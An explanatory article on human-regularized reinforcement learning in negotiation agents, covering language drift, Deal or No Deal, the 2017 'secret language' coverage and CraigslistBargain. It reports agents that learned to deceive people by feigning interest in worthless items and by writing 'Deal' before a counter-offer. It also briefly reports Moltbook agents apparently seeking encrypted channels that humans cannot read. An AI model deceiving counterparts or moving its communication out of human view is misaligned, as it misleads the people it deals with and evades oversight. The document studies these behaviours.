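# Human-regularized reinforcement learning in negotiation and Diplomacy dialogue agents

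## Why agents trained to win can stop making sense to people

Human-regularized reinforcement learning trains an agent to score well at a task while keeping its behavior close to how people do that task. It matters most when the agent has to work with people as well as against them, and negotiation is the standard example. However well a negotiator calculates, it will get poor deals if people can't understand its messages or if its moves follow rules they don't know. Facebook's 2017 Deal or No Deal agents, which haggled in English over a few objects, were an early example of this problem. The best-known attempt to solve it is Meta's CICERO, which in 2022 played the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiated with them in English.

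### Learning from people and learning from the score

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each possible move or word in a given situation, and training changes these probabilities. A chess program's policy might give one opening move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other moves. A language model's policy gives a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far. The model draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

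Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, trains a program to match records of what people did. The program receives a position from a real game, or the first part of a real conversation, and training raises the probability of whatever the human did next. The procedure does not reward winning. The clone picks up human habits, including bad ones, and often performs worse than the people it copies. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note this of clones in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

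In reinforcement learning, the agent plays and receives a score at the end (a win, a points total, the value of a deal), and training makes the choices that preceded good scores more likely. The score doesn't indicate which of fifty moves led to it or whether a person would have understood them.

The agent also needs other players to train with, and people are slow and expensive. In self-play, copies of the agent or closely related models fill the other seats. The opponents improve along with the agent, which keeps the practice hard, and simulated games cost almost nothing. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train a driving agent on about 63 years of simulated traffic in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

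### Where self-play stops being enough

Self-play has a theoretical guarantee only for some games, including two-player zero-sum games such as chess or two-handed poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that, if the game is balanced, will not lose on average whatever the opponent does. Certain self-play algorithms converge to such a strategy given enough computing. Intuitively, each copy of the agent trains against the other, so a habit that the other can exploit loses points and training removes it.

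An agent trained to win a two-player competitive game can do well against a human it has never met. There may be several optimal strategies, but *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that they are interchangeable against an optimal opponent, so it doesn't matter which one the agent learned. Human error doesn't hurt the agent either. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game in which the agent plans for the worst and picks a branch that guarantees it 3 points, then gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. When the game is changed so that both players share the reward, the agent picks a branch worth 8, expecting the human to make the matching move. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1.

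Even two players who make no mistakes can fail to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without conferring. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores a perfect 1.0 every time. If one member of that pair plays with a stranger who also favours the 1-point levers, they match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the pair's own score would never select it.

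The settled choice of lever is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives, such as driving on the left. *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a convention as a group of policies that score well with one another and markedly worse with policies from another group. Two such groups can earn identical scores in self-play. If one of them is the human group, the self-play score can't be used to identify it, and more training on that score will not help.

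People rely heavily on conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on restricted hints about colour or number. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often plays should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed 26 percentage points less often than that. Some of the gap may come from partners who tend to hint at playable cards, and casual players would probably show a smaller gap, because the games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions. Still, players were conveying a great deal of information beyond the literal hints. Trained agents also develop conventions, but different ones. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest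 card was playable, which no human would immediately guess.

Their experiment used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they struggled to match a behavioural clone, an agent trained only to imitate people, while an agent that had trained alongside a human model did much better. The pattern was the same with real people as partners, but weaker.

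Hu and colleagues proposed a form of self-play that uses no human data and trains an agent to cope with partners who break ties differently. An agent trained this way chooses the 0.9 lever, and in preliminary tests their Hanabi agents scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents did. But the method depends on something in the rules standing out, and nothing in the rules of a negotiation favors English, since any sound could stand for any offer. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues call language the clearest example of this problem because an agent trained from scratch with a free communication channel would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with infinite computing power.

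Whether agents trained to win stop making sense to people depends more on how much the task requires cooperation than on the number of players. Self-play from scratch produced superhuman play even in six-player poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper on CICERO, attributes this to poker offering few chances to cooperate. The problem does arise in driving, even though drivers don't talk to each other. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded their agent only for reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road, and it learned to drive aggressively through narrow gaps. Adding a penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving reduced the collisions it caused among replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7% of runs. However, the agent went off the road more often, in 1.4% of runs compared with 0.6%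 without the penalty.

### Language drift

Language drift is the gradual loss of human grammar or meaning when a language-using agent trains for task reward. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) describes how this usually happens. Developers first train a dialogue agent on human text, then tune it in a simulator to complete a task, and its syntax and meaning slowly deteriorate.

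*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Its agents played a game in which a speaker described one of two images and a listener had to pick it out.

- Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker, tuned on reward alone, described a picture with "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.
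- Semantic drift is the loss of word meaning. Another speaker wrote grammatical sentences but used "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift leaves both grammar and literal truth intact, while speaker and listener come to share an interpretation that people do not have.

Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind of drift to catch. In one round, the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures the listener had to choose between. A human could only guess, yet the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. The researchers speculated that the phrase might have come to mean a yellow hat or a darker image. To see whether this could happen in perfect English, they restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture. As they let joint training adjust more of the two agents, the trained listener's accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while human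 listeners' accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.88. A pair that invented its own code from scratch scored 0.98 together, but humans reading the code scored 0.5, which is chance.

Fixing one kind of drift may not fix another. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* that rewarding an agent for fluent-looking text reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve what the words meant.

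### Measuring the distance from human behaviour

To penalise an agent for leaving human behaviour, one needs a number for how far it has gone. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all options x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If an agent accepts a certain offer with probability 0.9 and people accept it with probability 0.5, the divergence of the agent from the people is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the people from the agent is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

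The direction of the divergence can make a large difference. If people accept half the time and the agent always accepts, the agent's divergence from people is only ln 2, about 0.69, but people's divergence from the agent is infinite, because people sometimes do something to which the agent gives zero probability. A penalty on D(agent ‖ human) strongly discourages moves that people almost never make, but only mildly discourages dropping some human options. The Diplomacy agents used this form. Cornelisse and colleagues penalised D(human ‖ agent), which pushes the agent to give some probability to every option people use.

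For text, researchers often report perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts human writing. They average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next, reverse the sign and exponentiate. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight words. Lower perplexity means that the model's predictions are closer to human usage, but it doesn't measure the quality of the messages that the model itself sends. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the fluency of such messages by scoring them under a separate language model, but a fluent sentence like "Mike has a hat" would pass that test even if the agent used it to mean something else.

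*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines drift as a KL divergence, D(human ‖ model), and applies it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. It proves that drift has no upper limit if the reward depends only on the answer, because the steps can then change in any way without lowering the reward. Drift is limited when a model is trained to imitate a fixed body of text. The experiments used small models and school mathematics problems, with other language models as readers. These readers found the reasoning of Llama and Gemma models harder to follow after reward training than after imitation training. Separate reward-trained runs of the same model were also worse at following one another, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. Rewarding only the answer does not always cause much drift, however.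 A Qwen model that could already solve most of the problems showed almost none.

They also prove that any cap on drift from human language lowers the best achievable reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that is completely certain of one answer counts as infinitely far from human language, however readable its steps. How much readability a model must give up in practice still has to be tested by experiment.

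Researchers can tie an agent to human behaviour at several points. They can train the agent on human examples alongside the reward, so that it keeps imitating people while it learns to win. They can freeze a listener that learned from human descriptions, so that speaker and listener cannot drift away from human usage together. They can put a KL penalty on each word, or have a frozen model write the candidate sentences and let reward affect only which one is sent. Lazaridou and colleagues tried all of these in the picture game. CICERO's KL penalty applied instead to moves in the game, and its language model learned by imitation alone.

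### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players, each a European power at the start of the twentieth century, compete for a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Before each main turn, players talk privately in pairs about anything they like, and their promises are not binding. All seven then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold, move or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Equal forces contesting a region usually end in a standoff, so a player without allies makes little progress. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

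Most games end without an outright winner. Researchers then commonly use the sum-of-squares score, in which each player's share is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If the seven players finish with 12, 8, 6, 5, 3, 0 and 0 centres, the leader holds 35% of the centres but gets 144/278 of the score, about 52%. An outright winner gets 100%. The seven scores add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, about 14.3%.

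Diplomacy players need conventions even when they can't exchange messages. A support order works only if it matches the supported move exactly, so two allies must agree on who attacks and who supports, and either arrangement works equally well. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the same self-play program twice from different random starting points, with no human data. When one agent from one run played against six copies of the agent from the other, it scored 7.5% in one pairing and 3.2% in the reverse.

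## Deal or No Deal: the 2017 negotiation agents

Facebook's negotiation agents had a much smaller task than a Diplomacy player does, with two parties negotiating one deal over about seven short messages. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a single neural network to read offers, decide how to respond and write the reply. Earlier programs that negotiated in natural language first translated each message into a formal code and then chose a type of reply. A single network can be trained on records of conversations alone, but training it to get better deals also changes the parameters that produce its English.

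### The task

Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats or balls) and have to divide it. Each player has private point values for the objects, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. Every type of object is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. The players write messages in turn until one signals that they have agreed. Each then separately enters the division they think they settled on, and conflicting entries give both players zero. After ten turns the players may stop without a deal, which also gives both zero.

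Lewis and colleagues print one human conversation about three books, two hats and a ball. The first player valued a book at 1 point, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1, while the second valued them at 2, 1 and 2. The first player asked for all the books and hats, the second asked for the ball and one of the books, and they agreed on the second player's terms. The first player scored 8 and the second 4, a total of 12. If the second player had also taken one of the hats, each would have scored 5, a total of 10. Players can therefore raise their combined score by finding out who values what, as well as compete over how to split it. This deal was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would give one player more without giving the other less.

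Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 example conversations from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid 15 cents per conversation and a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The conversations averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. The workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto optimal. The data is public, and researchers have since retrained large language models on the same task.

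### Learning from the conversations

Lewis and colleagues first trained an agent purely by imitation. They turned each conversation into two examples, one from each player's side, with markers showing which messages that player had written and which they had read. The network took that player's values as input and learned to predict every word of the conversation, including the other player's, and then the final division. Because it predicted both sides, it could also continue a conversation by itself.

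The imitation agent wrote fluent English, which was easier than in open conversation because people bargaining over items such as hats tend to use the same phrases. When the agent negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data. The vast majority of the rest were also fluent.

The agent bargained poorly, though. In slides about the work, Lewis and colleagues give the example of a player who announces that they will take everything and an agent that replies that this sounds good. Part of the reason is that a few stock phrases share the probability of accepting an offer, while the probability of making a counter-offer is spread over many possible sentences. The researchers also made likely words even likelier when the network wrote messages, which would tend to favour stock phrases further.

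### Training for points

Starting from the imitation agent, Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 simulated negotiations using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. After each negotiation, every word the agent had written received a credit:

R = 0.95^(T − t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's points, μ is its running average from earlier negotiations, T is the length of the conversation in words and t is the word's position. A positive R makes the word more likely in a similar context, and a negative R makes it less likely. If the agent scores 9 when its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 3, and a word 50 places earlier, near the start of a typical conversation, gets about 0.23. If the negotiation fails, r is zero and every word becomes less likely. A pointless repetition in a conversation that ended well gets about as much credit as the offer next to it.

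### How the agents kept their English

When Lewis and colleagues let both agents in a practice negotiation learn, the agents diverged from human language. To counter this, the researchers let only one agent learn, with a frozen imitation agent as its partner. They also made one imitation update, on a batch of 16 examples from human conversations, after every four reinforcement updates. With one reinforcement update per negotiation, that comes to roughly a thousand imitation updates over training.

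A frozen partner stops two agents from settling on a private code. If the learning agent starts using "ball" to mean "hat", the partner will still treat "ball" much as people in the data did, and the agent will get a worse deal. But the frozen partner doesn't penalise bad English directly. It responds to any string of words, and if a garbled message happens to draw a generous response, the reward makes that message more likely. The imitation updates counteract this by raising the probability of what people wrote, whatever deal it led to.

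How strongly each method keeps the agent close to human behaviour depends on the mix of updates and the size of each step. The slides describe reinforcement learning here as sensitive to such settings. Neither method measures or penalizes the agent's distance from human behaviour, as a KL penalty would.

Because the agents in this game make offers only in sentences, each imitation update pulls the agent toward human bargaining, including the human readiness to settle, as well as human English. In its June 2017 announcement, Facebook described an intended division of work, with supervised learning teaching the link between language and meaning and reinforcement learning helping to decide which message to send. However, the same network did both jobs. Later negotiators separated them by choosing a strategy first and then the wording.

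By the paper's own measure, reinforcement learning changed the agent's English little. Perplexity on unseen human conversations rose from 5.47 for the imitation agent to 5.86 afterward, meaning that the typical probability (a geometric mean) the agent gave to the word a person actually wrote fell from about 18.3% to 17.1%. Lewis and colleagues point out that this change could reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. For example, an agent that has learned to refuse poor offers will give a lower probability to a person accepting one.

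"Deal or No Deal?" doesn't report scores for agents trained without the frozen partner or the imitation updates. Its results therefore can't show how many points the agents lost by staying close to human data, or which of the two safeguards did more to preserve their English.

### Dialogue rollouts

Lewis and colleagues also found a way to pursue points without any further training. In dialogue rollouts, the agent tries out several messages in simulation before it sends one:

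1. The network writes 10 candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' messages.
3. At the end of each simulation, it predicts the final division and counts its own points. It multiplies these by the probability it gives to that division, because the players get nothing if their entries don't match.
4. It averages the five results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

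Each message the agent sends therefore requires 50 simulated endings. The paper's example uses two endings per candidate. The other player has offered the agent one book and wants everything else. If the agent accepts, it gets 1 point in both simulations. If it refuses and insists on all three hats, it gets 9 points in one and 6 in the other, an average of 7.5. So it refuses, whereas the imitation agent by itself might well have accepted.

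When the imitation agent writes the candidate messages, the reward affects only which one it sends. This keeps the wording of each message close to human usage, but the choice of message may differ from what a person would choose. Lazaridou and colleagues later tried a similar method in their picture game, with a frozen model writing the sentences.

Lewis and colleagues measured this difference by having each agent rank 2,083 distinct human messages from the test conversations and checking where the message the person had really sent came in the ranking. A random ranking would put it at about 1,042 on average. The imitation agent put it at 522 and the agent trained with reinforcement learning at 518, nearly the same. With rollouts it fell to 844, more than halfway to chance, and with both methods together to 860. So rollouts, which left the language model unchanged, moved the agent's choices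 much further from human ones than reinforcement learning did, even though reinforcement learning retrained the model.

### Results against the imitation agent and against people

Reinforcement learning and rollouts both improved scores against the imitation agent. With failed negotiations counted as zero, a second imitation agent averaged 5.4 points, compared with 7.1 for an agent trained with reinforcement learning, 7.3 for one using rollouts and 8.3 for one using both. The tougher agents also reached more deals. The combined agent reached a deal in 94.4% of negotiations, compared with 87.9% for the second imitation agent.

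Lewis and colleagues then tested the agents on Mechanical Turk workers, telling them that they were negotiating with other people. Few seemed to notice that they weren't. The agents' scores were much less impressive:

| Agent | Points per deal | Deals reached | Agent's average | Person's average | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.2 | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
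| Rollouts | 7.1 | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Both | 8.0 | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

An agent's average score across all negotiations is its points per deal multiplied by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, apart from rounding. The combined agent earned 8.0 points per deal but reached a deal in only 57.2% of negotiations, so it averaged about 4.6. The imitation agent earned 6.2 points per deal and reached a deal in 76.5% of negotiations, so it averaged about 4.7. At 8.0 points per deal, the combined agent would have needed to reach a deal in about 59% of negotiations to match the imitation agent, and 65% to match the agent that used rollouts alone.

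In negotiations with people, the agents trained with reinforcement learning averaged fewer points than the imitation-trained agent, although the paper's introduction states that they outperformed it. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0.4 points less than imitation, and the agent that combined it with rollouts scored 0.1 less. Only the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement learning beat imitation, by 0.5 points. The June 2017 preprint gives no margins of error, so the 0.1-point difference is best treated as a tie, and even the 0.5-point advantage is uncertain. The slides, which carry the title of the final conference version, chart the same scores.

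The claim does hold on two other measures. One is points per deal, which ignores failed negotiations. The other, which the slides chart, is the agent's average score minus the person's. This margin was −1.1 for imitation, −0.7 for reinforcement learning, −0.2 for rollouts and +0.4 for the combined agent. An agent can improve its margin by reducing the other player's score, even if its own score falls by a smaller amount. Reinforcement learning improved the margin this way, lowering the agent's average by 0.4 points and the person's by 0.8. An agent that made every person walk away would have a margin of zero, better than three of the four agents tested. The average including failures seems the fairest measure, since players are told to get as many points as they can.

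In the abstract of the final version, published in September 2017, Lewis and colleagues credit rollouts with dramatically improving performance. The figures support this claim better, although the gain was much larger against the imitation agent than against people.

Facebook said in its announcement that its best agent, the combined one, matched human negotiators because it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. This fairly describes how the agent did relative to its partner, but both sides scored well below the average for pairs of people, which was 6.0 points each, apparently with failures counted as zero. Pairs of people reached a deal 80.1% of the time. Facebook also said that people sometimes walk away while the model negotiates until it succeeds, but 43% of the combined agent's negotiations with people ended without an agreed division.

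The gap comes from the practice partner. Pressing harder made the imitation agent more likely to reach a deal, but it made people less likely to. People often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated partner captured this poorly. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* that practising against a model of an opponent helps only if it is a good model of whoever you will face. The frozen imitation agent's English was good enough to keep the learner's language from drifting, but the agent was much too agreeable to teach the learner how people bargain.

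### Fluent messages that misled or annoyed people

Some of the agents' worst habits appeared in good English, and the best known is feigning interest in items they did not value. In one negotiation, the combined agent valued two hats at 5 points each and the four books and the ball at nothing. It first asked for the hats and the books. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted and scored 6 to the agent's 10. By giving up the worthless books, the agent had made its real demand look like a concession. If they had taken one hat each and the person had kept everything else, the person would have scored 8 and the agent 5.

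Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this and conclude that the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to, but they give no count, so it is hard to know how common deception was. The method has no explicit step in which the agent works out what the other player believes, but rollouts can still produce a bluff. The network generates an opening demand for almost everything, the simulated partner tends to concede more after it, and the agent sends it because the average score is higher. This affects the person in the same way as a bluff based on reasoning about their beliefs. Training on human language offers little protection, since each sentence is ordinary English and, as Facebook noted, people regularly use the same tactic.

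The agents also repeated themselves. In one example from the slides, an agent wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times while the person, who needed two balls and the book, asked whether it was reading their messages. The two didn't reach a deal. Lewis and colleagues explain that restating a demand worked better on the imitation agent than on people.

A third habit was to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, messages that start this way usually come at the end, and the other player rarely continues bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned this pattern, so that opening with "Deal" seemed to make the partner more likely to accept the counter-offer.

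This resembles pragmatic drift, in which sentences stay fluent while their use moves away from what people expect. But the practice partner was frozen, so the two players had not developed a new shared meaning. The agent was exploiting the partner's usual response to the old meaning. Freezing the partner can't prevent that and may even make the exploit easier, since a partner that kept learning might eventually stop responding that way. Perplexity would also be a poor test for the problem, since an agent can predict human messages well and still send "Deal" at the wrong moment.

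### The "secret language" story

The published agents wrote readable English, but most of the public heard about agents that didn't. When Facebook explained in its announcement why it had frozen one agent, it mentioned that agents trained together had "developed their own language for negotiating". On 20 June 2017, the Atlantic published a sample in an article that Nextgov republished as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). One agent, labelled Bob, wrote variations on "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of full stops. The other, Alice, kept replying "balls have zero to me to me to me", with the last two words repeated up to eight times.

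Early coverage was fairly calm. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the agents' output was strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced from certain kinds of nonsense. In his Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he accepted that it could loosely be called a language, as machine code is, but he doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language and expected that no later languages would develop from it.

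By the end of July, news outlets were presenting the story as an emergency. Quartz cites a headline from the technology site BGR that said Facebook engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, recalls the Telegraph's version, that Facebook "shuts down robots after they invent their own language". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gizmodo found a British tabloid quoting a robotics professor who warned that similar technology in military robots could be lethal. The fact-checking site Snopes thought the timing was probably no coincidence, since Elon Musk's warning that AI was an existential threat was also in the news that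 month.

Mike Lewis had already told the magazine Fast Company that the team required the agents to write legibly because "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Week repeated this remark under a more dramatic headline, *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. On 31 July, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Batra posted a rebuttal on Facebook calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Netimperative, a digital marketing news site, quoted Batra as writing that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI, since otherwise every researcher who stops a job on a machine would be shutting down AI.

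The "shut down" part of the story was false. The team changed how it trained the agents and carried on. The June paper described the frozen partner and the imitation updates more than a month before headlines presented the change as a panicked reaction. The agents were a research experiment that Facebook had never released as a product.

The agents stopped writing normal English, but it is much less clear whether they invented a language. Batra explained drift by saying that an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, but this was an illustration and doesn't come from the transcript. Kahn interprets one of Bob's lines as an offer to take three objects and leave the rest, and describes the agents' language as an efficient shorthand. The published sample gives little support for either idea. Alice's reply hardly changes whatever Bob writes, and her longest is 20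 words, compared with an average of 7.6 in the human messages.

The evidence that the words carried information is weak. The best of it is a Facebook spokesperson's statement, in the Atlantic article, that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. But both agents could see the same pool of objects, so they might have matched their entries through a fixed habit, without communicating. A better test would be to change the number of repetitions in a message and see whether the other agent's entry changes too, but Lewis and colleagues didn't report one. Some of the repetition may have been filler that training reinforced because it appeared in conversations that ended well.

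In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for encrypted channels where humans couldn't read their messages. Batra told Kahn that it felt like watching the same film again, but the cause was almost certainly different. The 2017 agents drifted because training rewarded them for the outcomes of their conversations. The models on Moltbook had finished training and weren't learning from what happened there, although reading one agent's post could prompt others to write similar ones. Kahn attributes the requests to the models imitating human writing, including science fiction, and Batra noted that their training data had no doubt included news coverage of the 2017 experiment.

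## Negotiators that choose a strategy first and words second

When one network chooses both the strategy and the words, a reward for better deals can also change its grammar. Two research groups responded by using the reward to adjust only the choice of move and having a separate component put that move into words. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017), who had both worked on Deal or No Deal, trained a network to discover the possible moves from data. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote the list of moves by hand, which makes their system easier to follow.

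### Bargaining over Craigslist listings

He and colleagues wanted richer conversations than people have about books, hats and balls. They took 1,402 real advertisements from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of the classified-ads site Craigslist and had pairs of Mechanical Turk workers play buyer and seller. Both players saw the advertisement and the listing price. The buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of that price. Either player could quit or enter a formal offer for the other to accept or reject.

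The dataset, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 conversations. Their turns are about twice as long as those in Deal or No Deal, and their vocabulary is about five times as large. Workers praised the goods, appealed to sympathy and added side offers. One buyer offered $20 without the helmet, saying the purchase was for a daughter who delivers lemonade.

### Parser, manager and generator

The parser, one of the agent's three parts, turns each incoming message into a coarse dialogue act, made up of an intent and, where relevant, a price. It uses keyword rules to choose among about ten intents. For example, it labels a message "propose" if it contains the first price mentioned, "counter" if it gives a new price later on, "inquire" if it opens with a question word, and "unknown" if no rule fits.

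The manager is a neural network that reads the acts so far and picks the next one. It first learns to imitate human conversations that the parser has converted into acts, and reinforcement learning can then adjust it. Because the manager never handles sentences, rewards can't teach it ungrammatical or repetitive wording.

The generator reuses sentences that people wrote. It stores human messages as templates with the prices blanked out, and finds those that expressed the chosen intent in reply to the same kind of act. It ranks these templates by how similar the message each one originally answered is to the message the agent just received, then samples one of the top-ranked templates and fills in the price. CICERO later based its messages on planned moves in a broadly similar way, but used a language model to write them.

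### One exchange through the pipeline

One conversation in the dataset concerns a ten-year-old television listed at $275, for which the buyer's target was $192. The buyer complains that the price is high for such an old set and asks, "How about 150?" If the agent were the seller, it would respond in three steps:

1. The parser records propose(150). The complaint about the television's age disappears.
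2. The manager sees prices on a scale where the listing price is 1 and 70% of it, $192.50, is 0. The buyer's $150 becomes −0.52. Suppose the manager picks a counter-offer at 0.64, or about $245, which is what the human seller asked for.
3. The generator finds a counter-offer that someone once made in reply to a first proposal, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in 245.

The human seller had also offered free delivery if the buyer lived nearby, but the parser reduces that message to counter(245). The buyer asked for $225 with delivery, and the seller agreed. On the utility scale that He and colleagues used as a reward, each side scores 1 at its own target price and 0 at the midpoint between the two targets, here $233.50. The $225 deal is worth about 0.2 to the buyer and −0.2 to the seller, with or without delivery, so training on this reward can't teach the manager to trade delivery for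 a better price. The generator could also retrieve a sentence that promises delivery when the manager chose only a price, because the templates blank out only the prices.

### Rewarding words and rewarding acts

He and colleagues trained both act-based managers and ordinary word-by-word networks on three rewards: the agent's own utility, fairness (a smaller gap between the two sides' utilities), and the length of the conversation. Failing to agree earned −1. Every learner practised against a frozen partner trained by imitation. Mechanical Turk workers then negotiated with the finished agents and rated them from 1 to 5 on whether they had shown reasonable human behaviour.

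| Training | Agent chooses | Craigslist: human-likeness | Craigslist: utility | Craigslist: deals | Deal or No Deal: human-likeness | Deal or No Deal: points | Deal or No Deal: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (People) | – | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 78% |
| Imitation | Words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 70% |
| Imitation | Acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 3.2 | 5.2 | 67% |
| Imitation plus rules | Acts | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 72% |
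| Utility reward | Words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Utility reward | Acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 38% |
| Fairness reward | Words | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 79% |
| Fairness reward | Acts | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 77% |
| Length reward | Words | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 48% |
| Length reward | Acts | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 54% |

The Craigslist utilities appear to cover completed sales only, while the Deal or No Deal points appear to count failures as zero.

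People rated the act-based agent as more human-like than the word-based one under every reward and on both tasks. The word-based agents mostly repeated a few phrases. On Craigslist, three sentences made up 82% of what the utility-trained agent wrote, and each of the other two used only three sentences. The one trained for dialogue length told a seller that the item was "in good condition condition". The act-based agent trained for length kept people talking more naturally by asking questions, which made up 42% of its messages as a buyer, compared with 30% for the other models.

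This comparison somewhat favors the act-based agents. The word-based agents were trained without the interleaved imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used to protect their agents' English. The act-based agents reused human sentences and could hardly become ungrammatical, so when their Craigslist rating fell from 3.3 to 2.8 after utility training, the cause was probably how they bargained.

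It is doubtful that the act-based agents optimised their rewards in conversations with people, although He and colleagues conclude that the agents did so while remaining human-like. The utility-trained agent averaged its full target price when it made a sale, but it made one only 22% of the time. If a failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the agent averaged about −0.56, compared with −0.11 for the imitation manager it started from. If a failure counts as 0, the trained agent did better, averaging about 0.22 compared with 0.05. On Deal or No Deal, its average fell from 5.2 points to 3.3. On Craigslist, training for fairness left a wider gap between the two sides than imitation did (0.56 compared with 0.12), and training for length produced shorter conversations (11.8 messages compared with 14.0).

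The overly agreeable frozen partner again caused the problem, at least for the utility-trained agent, which learned never to concede. Separating strategy from wording does not fix this, because the manager still trains against the same poor model of a person.

The best-rated agent on both tasks used no reinforcement learning. It predicted the next intent from human data and used hand-written rules to fill in the details of the offer. On Craigslist, the rule was to split the difference, so with the buyer at $225 and the seller at $245 it would propose $235. Developers can easily write such rules for legible acts like counter-offers, but it is hard to write them for the internal state of a network that generates text word by word.

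### Grouping messages by what they lead to

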